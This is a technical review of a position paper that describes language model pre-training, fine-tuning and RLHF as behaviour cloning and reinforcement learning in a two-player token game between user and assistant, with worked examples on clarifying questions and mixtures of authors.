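# Language Model Training Stages as Behaviour Cloning and Policy Learning in Multi-Agent Settings

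## Language model training and the terms of reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT usually train one in three stages: pre-training on a very large body of text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model further using people's judgements of its answers. The first two stages come from statistics, and the third comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting to collect reward. *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (Liu, Sun and Li, 2024) proposes describing all three stages in terms of a game in which user and assistant take turns producing text. In this description, the first two stages copy recorded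 play and the third improves on it. The work is a position paper and reports no experiments.

### Tokens and the three stages

Language models work on tokens: short words, fragments of longer ones, punctuation marks, and a few special markers such as one that closes a speaker's turn. The vocabulary is fixed before training and usually runs from tens of thousands of tokens to somewhat over a hundred thousand. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. To write text, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text $w_1,\dots,w_T$ is therefore a product,

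$$p_\theta(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters.

Pre-training uses whatever good text its developers can collect. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled pages, academic PDFs and similar material. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 45 trillion tokens for a model that also takes images. The loss is the negative log-probability of the actual next token, averaged over the corpus. It includes every token, whoever wrote it, so if a document contains a question and its answer, the model is trained to predict both.

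Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with good answers written by people or other models. The loss has the same form as in pre-training, but it usually covers only the answer's tokens and treats the prompt as given. SFT also uses far less data than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a combined total of 45 billion tokens for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed Olmo 3's base training, less than one per cent of the pre-training figure.

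In RLHF, an annotator sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 per cent chance. Only the difference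 between scores affects this probability, so the scale has no natural zero. Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score minus a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers seldom run this sequence just once in production; they keep updating the preference data and the reward model.

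### What newer pipelines add

The three-stage picture is now an idealisation. Olmo 3 has a "mid-training" stage of 100 billion tokens between pre-training and fine-tuning. Its developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in this stage, so the model is trained on assistant-like text before SFT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows SFT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that DPO takes gradient steps directly on the preference data and needs no separate reward model.

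The larger change is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program supplies the reward, for instance by running unit tests on generated code or comparing a final number with the known answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses this method instead of RLHF because every prompt in its data allowed an unambiguous check, which removed the need for a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference training altogether.

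The DeepSeek models depart further from the textbook. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and merging more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. In this step, the student model generates text and is trained to bring its next-token probabilities on that text closer to those of the specialists. DeepSeek also dropped the conventional reward model and, for tasks that no simple program can check, had the model itself grade answers against written rubrics. By the time of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the company called the sequence of SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation the standard paradigm.

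A framework built around RLHF still applies when the reward comes from a program or another model instead of a person, because the mathematics of reinforcement learning is the same. On-policy distillation is harder to classify because it copies a teacher, as behaviour cloning does, but on text that the student wrote.

### One sentence as a decision process

Reinforcement learning models problems as Markov decision processes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) illustrates how text generation can be described in these terms with the sentence "The colour of the sky is blue". The prompt is "The colour of the sky", and the model adds two tokens, "is" and "blue".

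A *state* contains everything that affects what can happen next. Given the state, nothing earlier matters, which is called the Markov property. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so the first state $s_0$ is "The colour of the sky" and the second, $s_1$, is "The colour of the sky is". Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the latest token alone would not be enough, because it leaves out the history on which the continuation depends. An *action* is the choice of the next token. The *transition* rule determines which state follows, and for text it just appends the chosen token, so while the model is writing, the only randomness comes from the model's own choices.

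A *policy*, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A language model already is one. Suppose that in $s_0$ the model gives "is" a probability of 0.9, and that in $s_1$ it gives "blue" 0.6, "grey" 0.3 and "green" 0.1. (The numbers are invented.)

A *reward* is a number that the process produces after an action, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which here is two tokens long. Some problems use a discount factor to shrink later rewards, but language model developers commonly set it to 1, which leaves the rewards unchanged. States, actions, transitions, rewards and the discount factor make up the decision process.

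Text supplies all of these parts except the reward. Unlike a game of Go, which has a winner, a sentence has no score until someone decides how to score it. Sun and van der Schaar therefore call text generation a decision process with the reward missing. In the example, a rule gives a reward of 1 if the sentence ends in "blue" and 0 otherwise. As in ordinary RLHF, the reward comes once, at the end.

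The *action value* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. So $Q_\pi(s_1,\text{blue})=1$ and $Q_\pi(s_1,\text{grey})=0$. For the earlier choice, $Q_\pi(s_0,\text{is})=0.6$, because the model follows "is" with "blue" with probability 0.6. If training raises that probability to 0.8, the value of "is" also rises to 0.8, because an action's value depends on the policy followed afterwards.

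Many papers on RLHF use a coarser setup, called a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the state and the entire answer is a single action. This simplification is adequate for discussing reward models, but it leaves only one decision per episode, so results that depend on the number of decisions become uninformative.

### Cloning and the policy gradient

If the reward is missing but somebody has recorded good behaviour, a learner can copy the record. This is *behaviour cloning*, and it is older than language models: a driving system called ALVINN imitated human drivers in 1988. Given $N$ recorded pairs of a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took in it, cloning picks the policy

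$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i),$$

which gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability. If the record holds only the sentence about the sky, the model above scores $(\log 0.9+\log 0.6)/2\approx-0.31$. Training pushes that figure up towards zero, its ceiling.

This is the pre-training loss with the sign reversed, where the context is the state and the next token is the action. In this formal sense, pre-training is behaviour cloning by definition. Chan and colleagues wrote down the identity for both pre-training and SFT in the same month as Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues present as new the claim that pre-training clones the behaviour of an average and less than ideal assistant, and this claim could be wrong.

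Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and needs no demonstrator. Write $J(\theta)$ for the expected return of the policy $\pi_\theta$. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to move the parameters so that the return rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t Q_{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning differ in the source of the text and the weight given to each token. In reinforcement learning, the model generates text, and training computes the parameter change that would make each token more likely, then weights that change by the token's value. If the text is recorded instead of sampled and every weight is 1, the same calculation gives the gradient of the cloning objective, up to a constant factor.

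Of ten sampled continuations of "The colour of the sky is", about six will be "blue" and carry weight 1. The rest carry weight 0 and lose probability only because "blue" gains it. Practical algorithms subtract a baseline, the average return from the state, which is 0.6 here. "Blue" then has weight +0.4, while "grey" and "green" have −0.6, so training lowers their probability directly. The true $Q$ is unknown, so the algorithms have to estimate it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual choices: the simplest method uses each sample's own return, which is right on average but noisy, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most closely tied to RLHF, uses a learned baseline and limits the size of each update.

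The formula gives weight only to tokens that the model samples, so a model that gave "blue" a probability of zero would collect no reward and learn nothing from this rule. This is the practical reason for fine-tuning first. *What Broke & Why* describes a case in which a short pass of SFT over a few hundred well-formed examples enabled a model to succeed on some attempts, which gave reinforcement learning successes to reinforce.

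### Divergence, games and equilibrium

The penalty in RLHF needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is the usual one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of how much more likely $p$ makes them than $q$ does. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and their order matters a good deal. Suppose training changes the model's probabilities for the token after "is" from 0.6 for "blue", 0.3 for "grey" and 0.1 for "green" to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. With the new distribution first, the divergence is about 0.15. With the old one first, it is infinite, because the new model gives "green" zero probability and the old one does not. Cloning amounts to minimising the divergence with the demonstrator first, so it penalises a model heavily for ruling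 out anything in the record. The RLHF penalty and DeepSeek's distillation loss put the model in training first, and both penalise a model less for dropping some of its options.

So far only one party has been making decisions, but a conversation has two. Game theory models this as a *turn-taking game*, in which the players move alternately, can see what has happened so far, and each have their own return. In Liu and colleagues' version, a move is one token, and a special marker hands the turn to the other player. If the user's policy is fixed, the assistant again faces an ordinary decision process, with the user as part of the environment. If both policies can change, "the best policy" is no longer well defined on its own, because what is best for one player depends on what the other does.

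Game theorists most often use the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies such that neither player can raise their own expected return by changing only their own policy. An equilibrium can still give both players less than another pair of policies would. For example, suppose a user and an assistant can each write in French or English, and each gets 2 if both write French, 1 if both write English and 0 if they differ. Both writing English is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0.

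Liu and colleagues want a single framework because pre-training and RLHF are treated as separate paradigms, which makes it hard to reason about the training pipeline as a whole. Yang and colleagues add the more practical point that, without shared terms, it is difficult to tell whether two training methods differ in substance or only in presentation. When they sorted the language-model literature by the categories of reinforcement learning, they found many policy-gradient methods but few built on learning $Q$.

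The larger benefit of describing language model training in the terms of reinforcement learning is that existing theorems may apply to it. Researchers on imitation have worked out how copying errors build up over a long run of decisions, and game theorists have studied when players who learn against each other settle into an equilibrium. If training a language model is an instance of either problem, those results carry over without new proofs, provided that their assumptions hold for text. A guarantee that requires the demonstrator's record to include every state, for example, will never apply, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different texts of ten tokens.

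## A conversation as a two-player game of tokens

Whether a theorem about games applies to a chat assistant depends on exactly how the game is defined. Liu and colleagues model a conversation as an extensive-form game, which is how game theorists describe games played move by move, such as chess. Each possible conversation is a path through a tree, with a state at each node, a token on each edge and a finished conversation at each leaf.

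### The parts of the game

The game is a tuple $G=\langle\mathcal N,\mathcal S,\mathcal Z,\mathcal A,P,T,r\rangle$. The players are $\mathcal N=\{1,2\}$, where 1 is the user and 2 is the assistant. As in the single-player process, a state $s\in\mathcal S$ is the text so far, an action $a$ is a token from the vocabulary $\mathcal A$, and the deterministic transition function $T(s,a)=[s,a]$ appends the token to the text, but now either player can add tokens. The set $\mathcal Z$ contains the finished conversations. The player function $P(s)$ gives the player whose turn it is, and the reward function $r^i(s,a)$ gives player $i$'s reward for each token.

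In the paper's example, the user writes "Who is Harry Potter?". It is still the user's turn after the question mark, because the user could go on writing. The turn passes only when the user produces a special end token, which changes $P$ from 1 to 2. The assistant then writes "Harry", "Potter", "is" and so on, until it produces its own end token and the turn returns to the user. The end tokens are part of the state, so $P$ can be found by counting them. The user moves next if the number is even, and the assistant if it is odd. Ending a turn is therefore an action like any other, and training can make it more or less likely.

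The policy profile $\pi=(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ fixes the probability of every conversation. Liu and colleagues write it as one product over all the tokens, each with the policy of whoever was writing. Grouping the factors by player gives

$$d^\pi(z)=\prod_{t:\,P(s_t)=1}\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\ \prod_{t:\,P(s_t)=2}\pi^2(a_t\mid s_t).$$

If users open with a certain question one time in a hundred, and the assistant answers it in certain words one time in twenty, the probability of that exchange is the product of the two, 0.0005. The logarithm of this product is the sum of a user term and an assistant term, so the objective for cloning a whole conversation is the sum of the objectives for cloning each player. The two problems would be independent if each player had a separate model, but in practice one network models both, so training it on the user's tokens also changes how it generates the assistant's.

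Each player's return $R^i(z)$ is the sum of that player's rewards over the conversation, including rewards that arrive while the other player is writing. (Elsewhere the paper lists a token's log-probability as the reward, which suits imitation better than RLHF.) The expected return, $R^i(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\sum_z d^\pi(z)R^i(z)$, depends on both policies, even though each player has a separate reward function. The two returns may always sum to zero, as in chess, always be equal, or be related more loosely. The paper's proposals for adversarial training start from the zero-sum case, and those for cooperative training start from the equal-return case.

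### Fixing the user's policy

If $\pi^1$ stays fixed and only the assistant learns, the user becomes part of the assistant's environment. The transition probabilities between the states in which the assistant has to move are then

$$\Pr(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a \text{ is an ordinary token and } s'=[s,a],\\[4pt] \prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi^1(u_j\mid s,a,u_1,\dots,u_{j-1}) & \text{if } a \text{ is the end token and } s'=[s,a,u_1,\dots,u_m],\end{cases}$$

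where $u_1,\dots,u_m$ is the user's next message, including its end token. All the environment's randomness enters when the assistant stops writing. Any reward that the assistant receives during the user's message, for a thank-you or a complaint perhaps, counts towards the expected reward of the end token that came before it. The result is the induced decision process, and maximising $R^2(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ over $\pi^2$ alone is ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning.

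A user with a fixed policy can still react to what the assistant writes, and can behave at random. One policy can also represent a whole population. If half of all users are patient and half are not, the probabilities of the next message shift as it becomes clearer during the conversation which kind of user is present. Assuming a fixed policy excludes only a user who changes in response to the assistant's training.

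Liu and colleagues start from perfect information, meaning that both players see everything relevant. In practice, only the user knows what they want. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) therefore add a hidden intent to the game and let the user's policy depend on it. When they fix that policy, they get a partially observable decision process, in which the assistant has to infer the intent from the messages. They state that its solution is optimal with respect to the user model. The token history can still serve as the state in this single-agent problem, provided that the reward for each history is an average over the intents that fit it. Hidden intent matters to the full game, however, because in a perfect-information game two people who had typed the same words would have to follow the same policy from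 then on.

### The three claims

Liu and colleagues hold the user fixed and claim that pre-training clones an "average" assistant, whose policy is sub-optimal. They treat documents as approximate logs of past games, in which formatting such as HTML tags may mark where a question ends and an answer begins. They consider these logs valuable mainly because there are so many of them.

On this account, supervised fine-tuning clones the optimal assistant, whose moves human experts typically supply. RLHF then keeps the user policy fixed and learns a policy for the assistant. It samples new conversations from the current pair of policies and applies the policy gradient to the assistant's tokens.

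The last claim covers more than ordinary RLHF, in which the episode ends with the model's answer. In that setting, the user's policy affects only which prompts appear, so the second line of the transition formula never applies.

The claim about fine-tuning has a different problem: which assistant is optimal depends on the user.

### The asking-back example

Suppose that a user asks how long to boil an egg and does not mention whether the yolk should be soft or hard. Of the people who ask in these words, 60 per cent want it hard. The assistant can give the time for a hard yolk at once, or it can ask which the user wants. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Asking costs 0.2, for the user's time. With probability $q$ the user clarifies and gets the right answer, and otherwise the user leaves with nothing. (The numbers are invented.) The two action values are

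$$Q(\text{answer})=0.6,\qquad Q(\text{ask})=q-0.2.$$

At $q=0.9$, asking is worth 0.7, so the assistant should ask. At $q=0.7$, asking is worth 0.5, so the assistant should answer. The tokens, transitions and rewards are the same in both cases and only the user's policy differs, so the optimal assistant is undefined until we specify the user's policy.

Even $q$ does not describe the user fully enough to determine whether the assistant should ask. Suppose a user who does not clarify stays and writes "just tell me". The assistant can then fall back on its guess, so asking is worth $q+0.6(1-q)-0.2$. At $q=0.7$ this is 0.68, which again makes asking better than answering at once. Or suppose half of the users who get a wrong answer object to it, which lowers the payoff by 0.2, and then get the right one. Answering at once is then worth $0.6+0.4\times0.5\times0.8=0.76$, more than asking was worth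 even at $q=0.9$.

Nash equilibrium, the solution that Liu and colleagues propose when both sides learn, does not determine a unique assistant policy here either. Suppose the user receives the same return as the assistant. If the assistant asks and the user always clarifies, each gets 0.8, and neither can gain by changing policy alone. But it is also an equilibrium for the assistant to answer at once and the user to ignore all questions. The assistant would get −0.2 if it started asking, and the user's response to questions doesn't affect the return when none are asked. Requiring both players to choose well even in states that play never reaches would rule out this second equilibrium, but the paper's definition does not require this.

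The example follows an old rule in decision theory, which is to ask when the expected improvement in the outcome exceeds the penalty for asking. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this rule to language model agents. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures the improvement using optimisation tasks in which a solver computes how far each missing fact can change the best decision. In the egg example, knowing the user's wish raises the expected value from 0.6 for a guess to a certain 1, an improvement of 0.4 before subtracting the penalty for asking.

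Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, an assistant that makes this comparison before it replies. It keeps a weighted list of what the user might mean, uses a language model to simulate the user's possible answers, and asks only if it estimates that asking is worth more than acting. In a household task with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when given example users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a test on ambiguous factual questions with a small model, once users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer clarifications overall, while every other method needed more, which is the same reversal as in the egg example. The users in these experiments were language models, so the results apply to the way those simulated users clarify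 and correct.

One direct test with real people comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026). *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* describes the user as the transition dynamics of the assistant's environment. They trained several copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the instructed simulator won 51 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58 per cent.

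Role-playing models tend to write cooperative, well-organised messages, so training an assistant with them is something like training it with a high-$q$ user. On a separate benchmark, Suh and colleagues found the largest gap between the two assistants in creative writing, about 13 percentage points, and no significant gap in mathematics or coding. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because a mathematics problem usually has one right answer whoever is asking. Leaving the user unspecified may therefore do little harm for such tasks.

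### Token, response or turn

Liu and colleagues make each token an action. Other researchers use the whole response or the whole turn, and for a single answer this choice matters less than it seems to. The log-probability of an answer $y$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If one reward $R$ arrives at the end, without discounting, then every token's sampled return is $R$, and

$$\sum_t R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)=R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

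The left side is the token-level update, and the right side is the update for a bandit, where the entire answer is one action. The two are equal, but the token view also makes it possible to learn a value for unfinished answers, which may reduce the noise in the estimates.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this is unnecessary in RLHF, since only full answers earn a true reward and the fine-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. In their experiments with models such as Llama-7B, a plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 per cent in win rate, and treating the whole answer as one action preserved performance. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) makes the case for treating each token as an action by replacing the single score for the whole answer with a reward for each token. Tokens in the same answer can then have different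 returns, so the equality above no longer holds. Lambert notes that PPO-style methods with a learned value function take the token view, while methods such as GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, usually give the whole answer one weight.

The choice matters more in conversations with more than one turn, because a bandit cannot represent the user's reply. *SeeUPO* (2026) treats whole sequences as actions, which makes a single-turn task a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task a standard decision process with real transitions. For example, a conversation in which the assistant writes three replies of 200 tokens each has three actions if each reply is an action, and 600 if each token is.

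| Action | Decisions by the assistant | What can follow an action | Where the value of asking back comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 600 | Another token, or a user message after the end token | Rewards after the user's reply |
| Turn | 3 | A user message | Rewards after the user's reply |
| Response, scored alone | 1 in each of three separate problems | Nothing | The score for the question itself |

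The same game can be modelled in tokens or in turns, but the two do not suit learning algorithms equally well. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that a token-level state grows by one token at a time until a user or a tool responds, and then jumps by a whole block of text. These jumps add noise to the learned value function, which is a reason to model the game in turns. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two by keeping tokens as the actions and placing each turn's reward on its end token.

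Scoring each response alone works badly for the egg question, because the score of "Soft or hard?" would have to include the chance that the user replies and the quality of the answer that follows. An annotator who compares two responses sees neither. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that annotators therefore prefer a complete answer that presumes too much. They instead had simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, reply to each clarifying question. The model then gave its final answers, and the question was ranked by how many users got the answer they expected. If a direct answer and a clarifying question tied, the direct answer ranked higher. On a test set of 1,960 questions, three models of seven to eight billion parameters scored 4 to 5 per cent higher on F1, a measure of overlap with the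 correct answers, than when trained with the usual labels.

Looking one turn ahead was enough to make asking questions worthwhile. But the simulated users answered almost any question relevant to what they meant, so $q$ was close to 1 for a good question, and only the tie rule penalised asking. *CollabLLM* (2025) looks further ahead, scoring each response by the simulated conversation that follows it. In its user study with 201 judges, satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and the time users spent fell by 10.4 per cent.

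### How much of the framework was new

Liu and colleagues present only one of their three claims as new, the one about pre-training. Nine months earlier, in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) had identified the pre-training loss with the classic behaviour-cloning loss. They had also observed that web text only approximates what users want from a model and contains errors that need correcting. A demonstrator whose record is full of errors is sub-optimal, whether or not anyone uses the term, so the claim, taken literally, is not new.

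The token-level decision process was not new either. Xu and colleagues defined one with deterministic transitions. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) defined another and noted that RLHF in practice reduces it to a bandit problem. Neither process has a second player. In Xu and colleagues' process, a prompt is drawn from a fixed distribution, the model responds, and the episode ends. Xu and colleagues also divide the pre-training corpus into prompts and responses and apply the loss only to the responses, whereas Liu and colleagues include the tokens of both players.

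Like Liu and colleagues' paper, *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month, models dialogue as an extensive-form game. Its version has a function for whose turn it is, private information and a payoff for each player. The players' actions are instructions to a language model, such as to write in an assertive tone or to propose Monday for a meeting, and the exact wording that results is a matter of chance. Standard software can compute an approximate equilibrium with so few actions, but not for a tree with a hundred thousand branches at every node.

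The remaining original contribution is to combine a game in which user and assistant both move token by token with an interpretation of all three training stages within that game. Treating each token as a move is now standard, but including the user as a second player is not. Yang and colleagues (2026) give as the default a formulation in which an episode runs from the first token of a response to its end token, so it stops where the user would start writing. Researchers who model both parties tend to choose larger actions and hidden information. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats sales calls and negotiations as a game in which each move is a whole utterance and each side has private knowledge and its own reward.

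### Prompting, chain of thought and hallucination

Liu and colleagues also use the framework to explain several habits of language models. It follows from the definitions that a different prompt can change the answer, because the prompt is part of the state and a policy gives different probabilities in different states. To explain why clearer prompts give *better* answers, they add partial observability and argue that a clear prompt leaves less doubt about what the user wants. With that addition, the argument is sound for an ideal assistant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate the classical result that free information never lowers the expected reward of somebody who uses it to choose the best action. If the user writes "soft-boiled" in the first message, the assistant's expected reward rises from 0.6 to 1. However, nothing in the game ensures that a trained model will use the information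 in the prompt.

Chain of thought, where a model writes out reasoning before its answer, gets the same explanation in the paper: the reasoning gives a clearer indication of the true state. This does not follow, and for an ideal reasoner it is false. Let $\theta$ be the user's hidden intent, $s$ the conversation so far and $c$ the reasoning. The assistant samples $c$ from its own policy, which has access to $s$ and not to $\theta$. By Bayes' rule,

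$$P(\theta\mid s,c)=\frac{P(\theta\mid s)\,\pi^2(c\mid s)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta'\mid s)\,\pi^2(c\mid s)}=P(\theta\mid s).$$

If 60 per cent of users wanted a hard yolk before the assistant started reasoning, 60 per cent still do afterwards. Only the user's reply or another outside source, such as a search result, can change that figure. Written reasoning may well help a real network work out consequences of $s$ that it could not compute in one step. The game cannot represent this benefit, which comes from the network's limited computation, because a policy in the game can be any function from states to probabilities.

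The experiments with REVOIR fit this distinction, since more reasoning did not substitute for asking clarifying questions. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini, one of the comparison models, produced small and irregular gains in correctness, and the model asked for very few clarifications at any effort level above low.

The account of hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements, has the weakest connection to the formalism. Liu and colleagues describe the norms of language, including truthfulness, as the rules of the game, and attribute violations to the model's lack of a "world model" against which it could check facts. But their formal definition makes every token in the vocabulary a legal move in every state, so a false sentence breaks no rule. The tuple also contains no facts that could make a sentence true or false. A reward that penalised false statements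 could bring truth into the framework, which would then predict that training makes such statements less likely. That prediction would follow from the reward alone, without a second player or a world model.

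## Whose behaviour pre-training clones

Minimising the pre-training loss clones the behaviour of whoever wrote the corpus. Whether the result is Liu and colleagues' "average" assistant depends on whether the corpus records an assistant's behaviour and on what "average" means for text written by millions of people.

### Both players, or only one

Because the pre-training loss covers questions as well as answers, pre-training fits the whole policy profile $(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, and only $\pi^2$ is an assistant.

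Developers can use a model that can continue a conversation from either side to simulate users, because its predictions of the user's turns supply the transition probabilities of the induced decision process. Xu and colleagues similarly observe that one pre-trained model can serve as policy, reward function and environment simulator at once. Later training may damage the ability to simulate users. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that turning a model into an assistant removes its flexibility to take on whatever personality fits the context. That would help to explain why Suh and colleagues got so little from a simulated user that was an assistant model instructed to act like a user.

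Much of the corpus has no second player, because nobody replies to a novel, a statute or a file of source code. The game can still represent such a document if one player writes every token, but the text doesn't determine whether that player is the user or the assistant. The document contains no assistant behaviour if the user wrote it, and is an answer without a question if the assistant did. Liu and colleagues suggest converting unstructured text into questions and answers before training. This would make their description more accurate by changing the data, but they leave open whether it would improve the model.

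Even where the text contains questions and answers, the people answering were seldom assistants. Someone replying on a forum has opinions and may be trying to win an argument. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out the view that later training assembles the assistant, including its values, from fragments of many speakers. On this view, pre-training clones those speakers, and developers later make an assistant from them. Corpora that include assistant-like text, such as Olmo 3's mid-training data, are a partial exception.

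### A mixture of authors

What the clone of a mixed population does follows from the loss. Let $z$ stand for a kind of author, $p(z)$ for the share of documents that this kind writes, and $\pi_z$ for its policy. An author of kind $z$ produces the text $s$ with probability $\pi_z(s)$, the product of that author's token probabilities. The share of documents that begin with $s$ is then $\sum_z p(z)\,\pi_z(s)$, and the share that begin with $s$ and continue with token $a$ is $\sum_z p(z)\,\pi_z(s)\,\pi_z(a\mid s)$. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the frequency with which $a$ follows $s$ in the corpus. The expected loss at $s$ equals the entropy of those frequencies plus the KL divergence from them to the model, so it is lowest when the model matches them exactly:

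$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_z P(z\mid s)\,\pi_z(a\mid s),\qquad P(z\mid s)=\frac{p(z)\,\pi_z(s)}{\sum_{z'}p(z')\,\pi_{z'}(s)}.$$

The clone averages the authors' policies, weighting each author by the probability, given the text so far, that this author is writing. This result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the mixture. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula for language models, with a hidden variable for whatever the writers knew, felt or intended that is missing from the text.

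Suppose that careful authors, who answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, write half of all question-and-answer documents. Careless authors, who answer 30 per cent correctly, write the other half. (The numbers are invented.) The clone's first answer is right with probability $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3=0.6$. If the document already contains a wrong answer, the probability that its author is careful falls to

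$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.7}=0.125,$$

and the next answer is right with probability $0.125\times0.9+0.875\times0.3=0.375$.

| Answers in the text so far | Probability that the author is careful | Probability that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| One right | 75% | 75% |
| Two right | 90% | 84% |
| One wrong | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Two wrong | 2% | 31.2% |

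So "average" is correct for the first answer, when there are no clues about the author, and for the corpus as a whole, because the cases in the table average out to 60 per cent. It is wrong for most individual documents, because no author in this population is right 60 per cent of the time, and after a few answers the clone isn't either.

Training rewards a model for working out who is writing, because doing so makes the text easier to predict. A model that always gives the second answer a 60 per cent chance of being right has an average loss of 0.673. Taking the first answer into account reduces the loss to 0.602. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) surveys experiments and concludes that real models can infer properties of the agent likely to have produced a text, including beliefs and goals, and that a model's representation of these properties influences what it generates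 next. He limits the claim to this narrow sense and describes the models of the time as error-prone.

Some newer evidence comes from models' internal activations. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a character trait, and pushing the activations along it strengthens or weakens the trait in the output. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such vectors for four traits within the first 0.22 per cent of Olmo 3's pre-training, and they remained largely effective for steering the finished chat model. This fits the idea that representing the speaker helps a model to predict text from early in training, but it does not show that the network computes anything like $P(z\mid s)$. *R²A* (2026), which writes a model's behaviour as a similar average over personas, notes that the formula describes only the overall behaviour and does not require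 separate parts of the network for choosing a persona and acting it out.

Prompting can improve answers by changing the weights in the mixture, as well as by conveying what the user wants. A prompt written like the work of a careful author raises the weight on careful authors, so the answers should improve even if the prompt adds no information about the question. The weights also depend on the topic. If careful authors write three quarters of the documents about chemistry, the clone's first answer to a chemistry question is right 75 per cent of the time.

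### Self-generated text as evidence

The table assumes that a person wrote the earlier answers. When the model is in use, it writes them itself. Suppose it samples a wrong answer to the first question, which has a 40 per cent chance of happening. The error came from random sampling and gives no information about who is writing, so the weights should stay at one half each and the next answer should be right 60 per cent of the time. But the clone takes only the text as input, and after this text it gives a right answer 37.5 per cent of the time.

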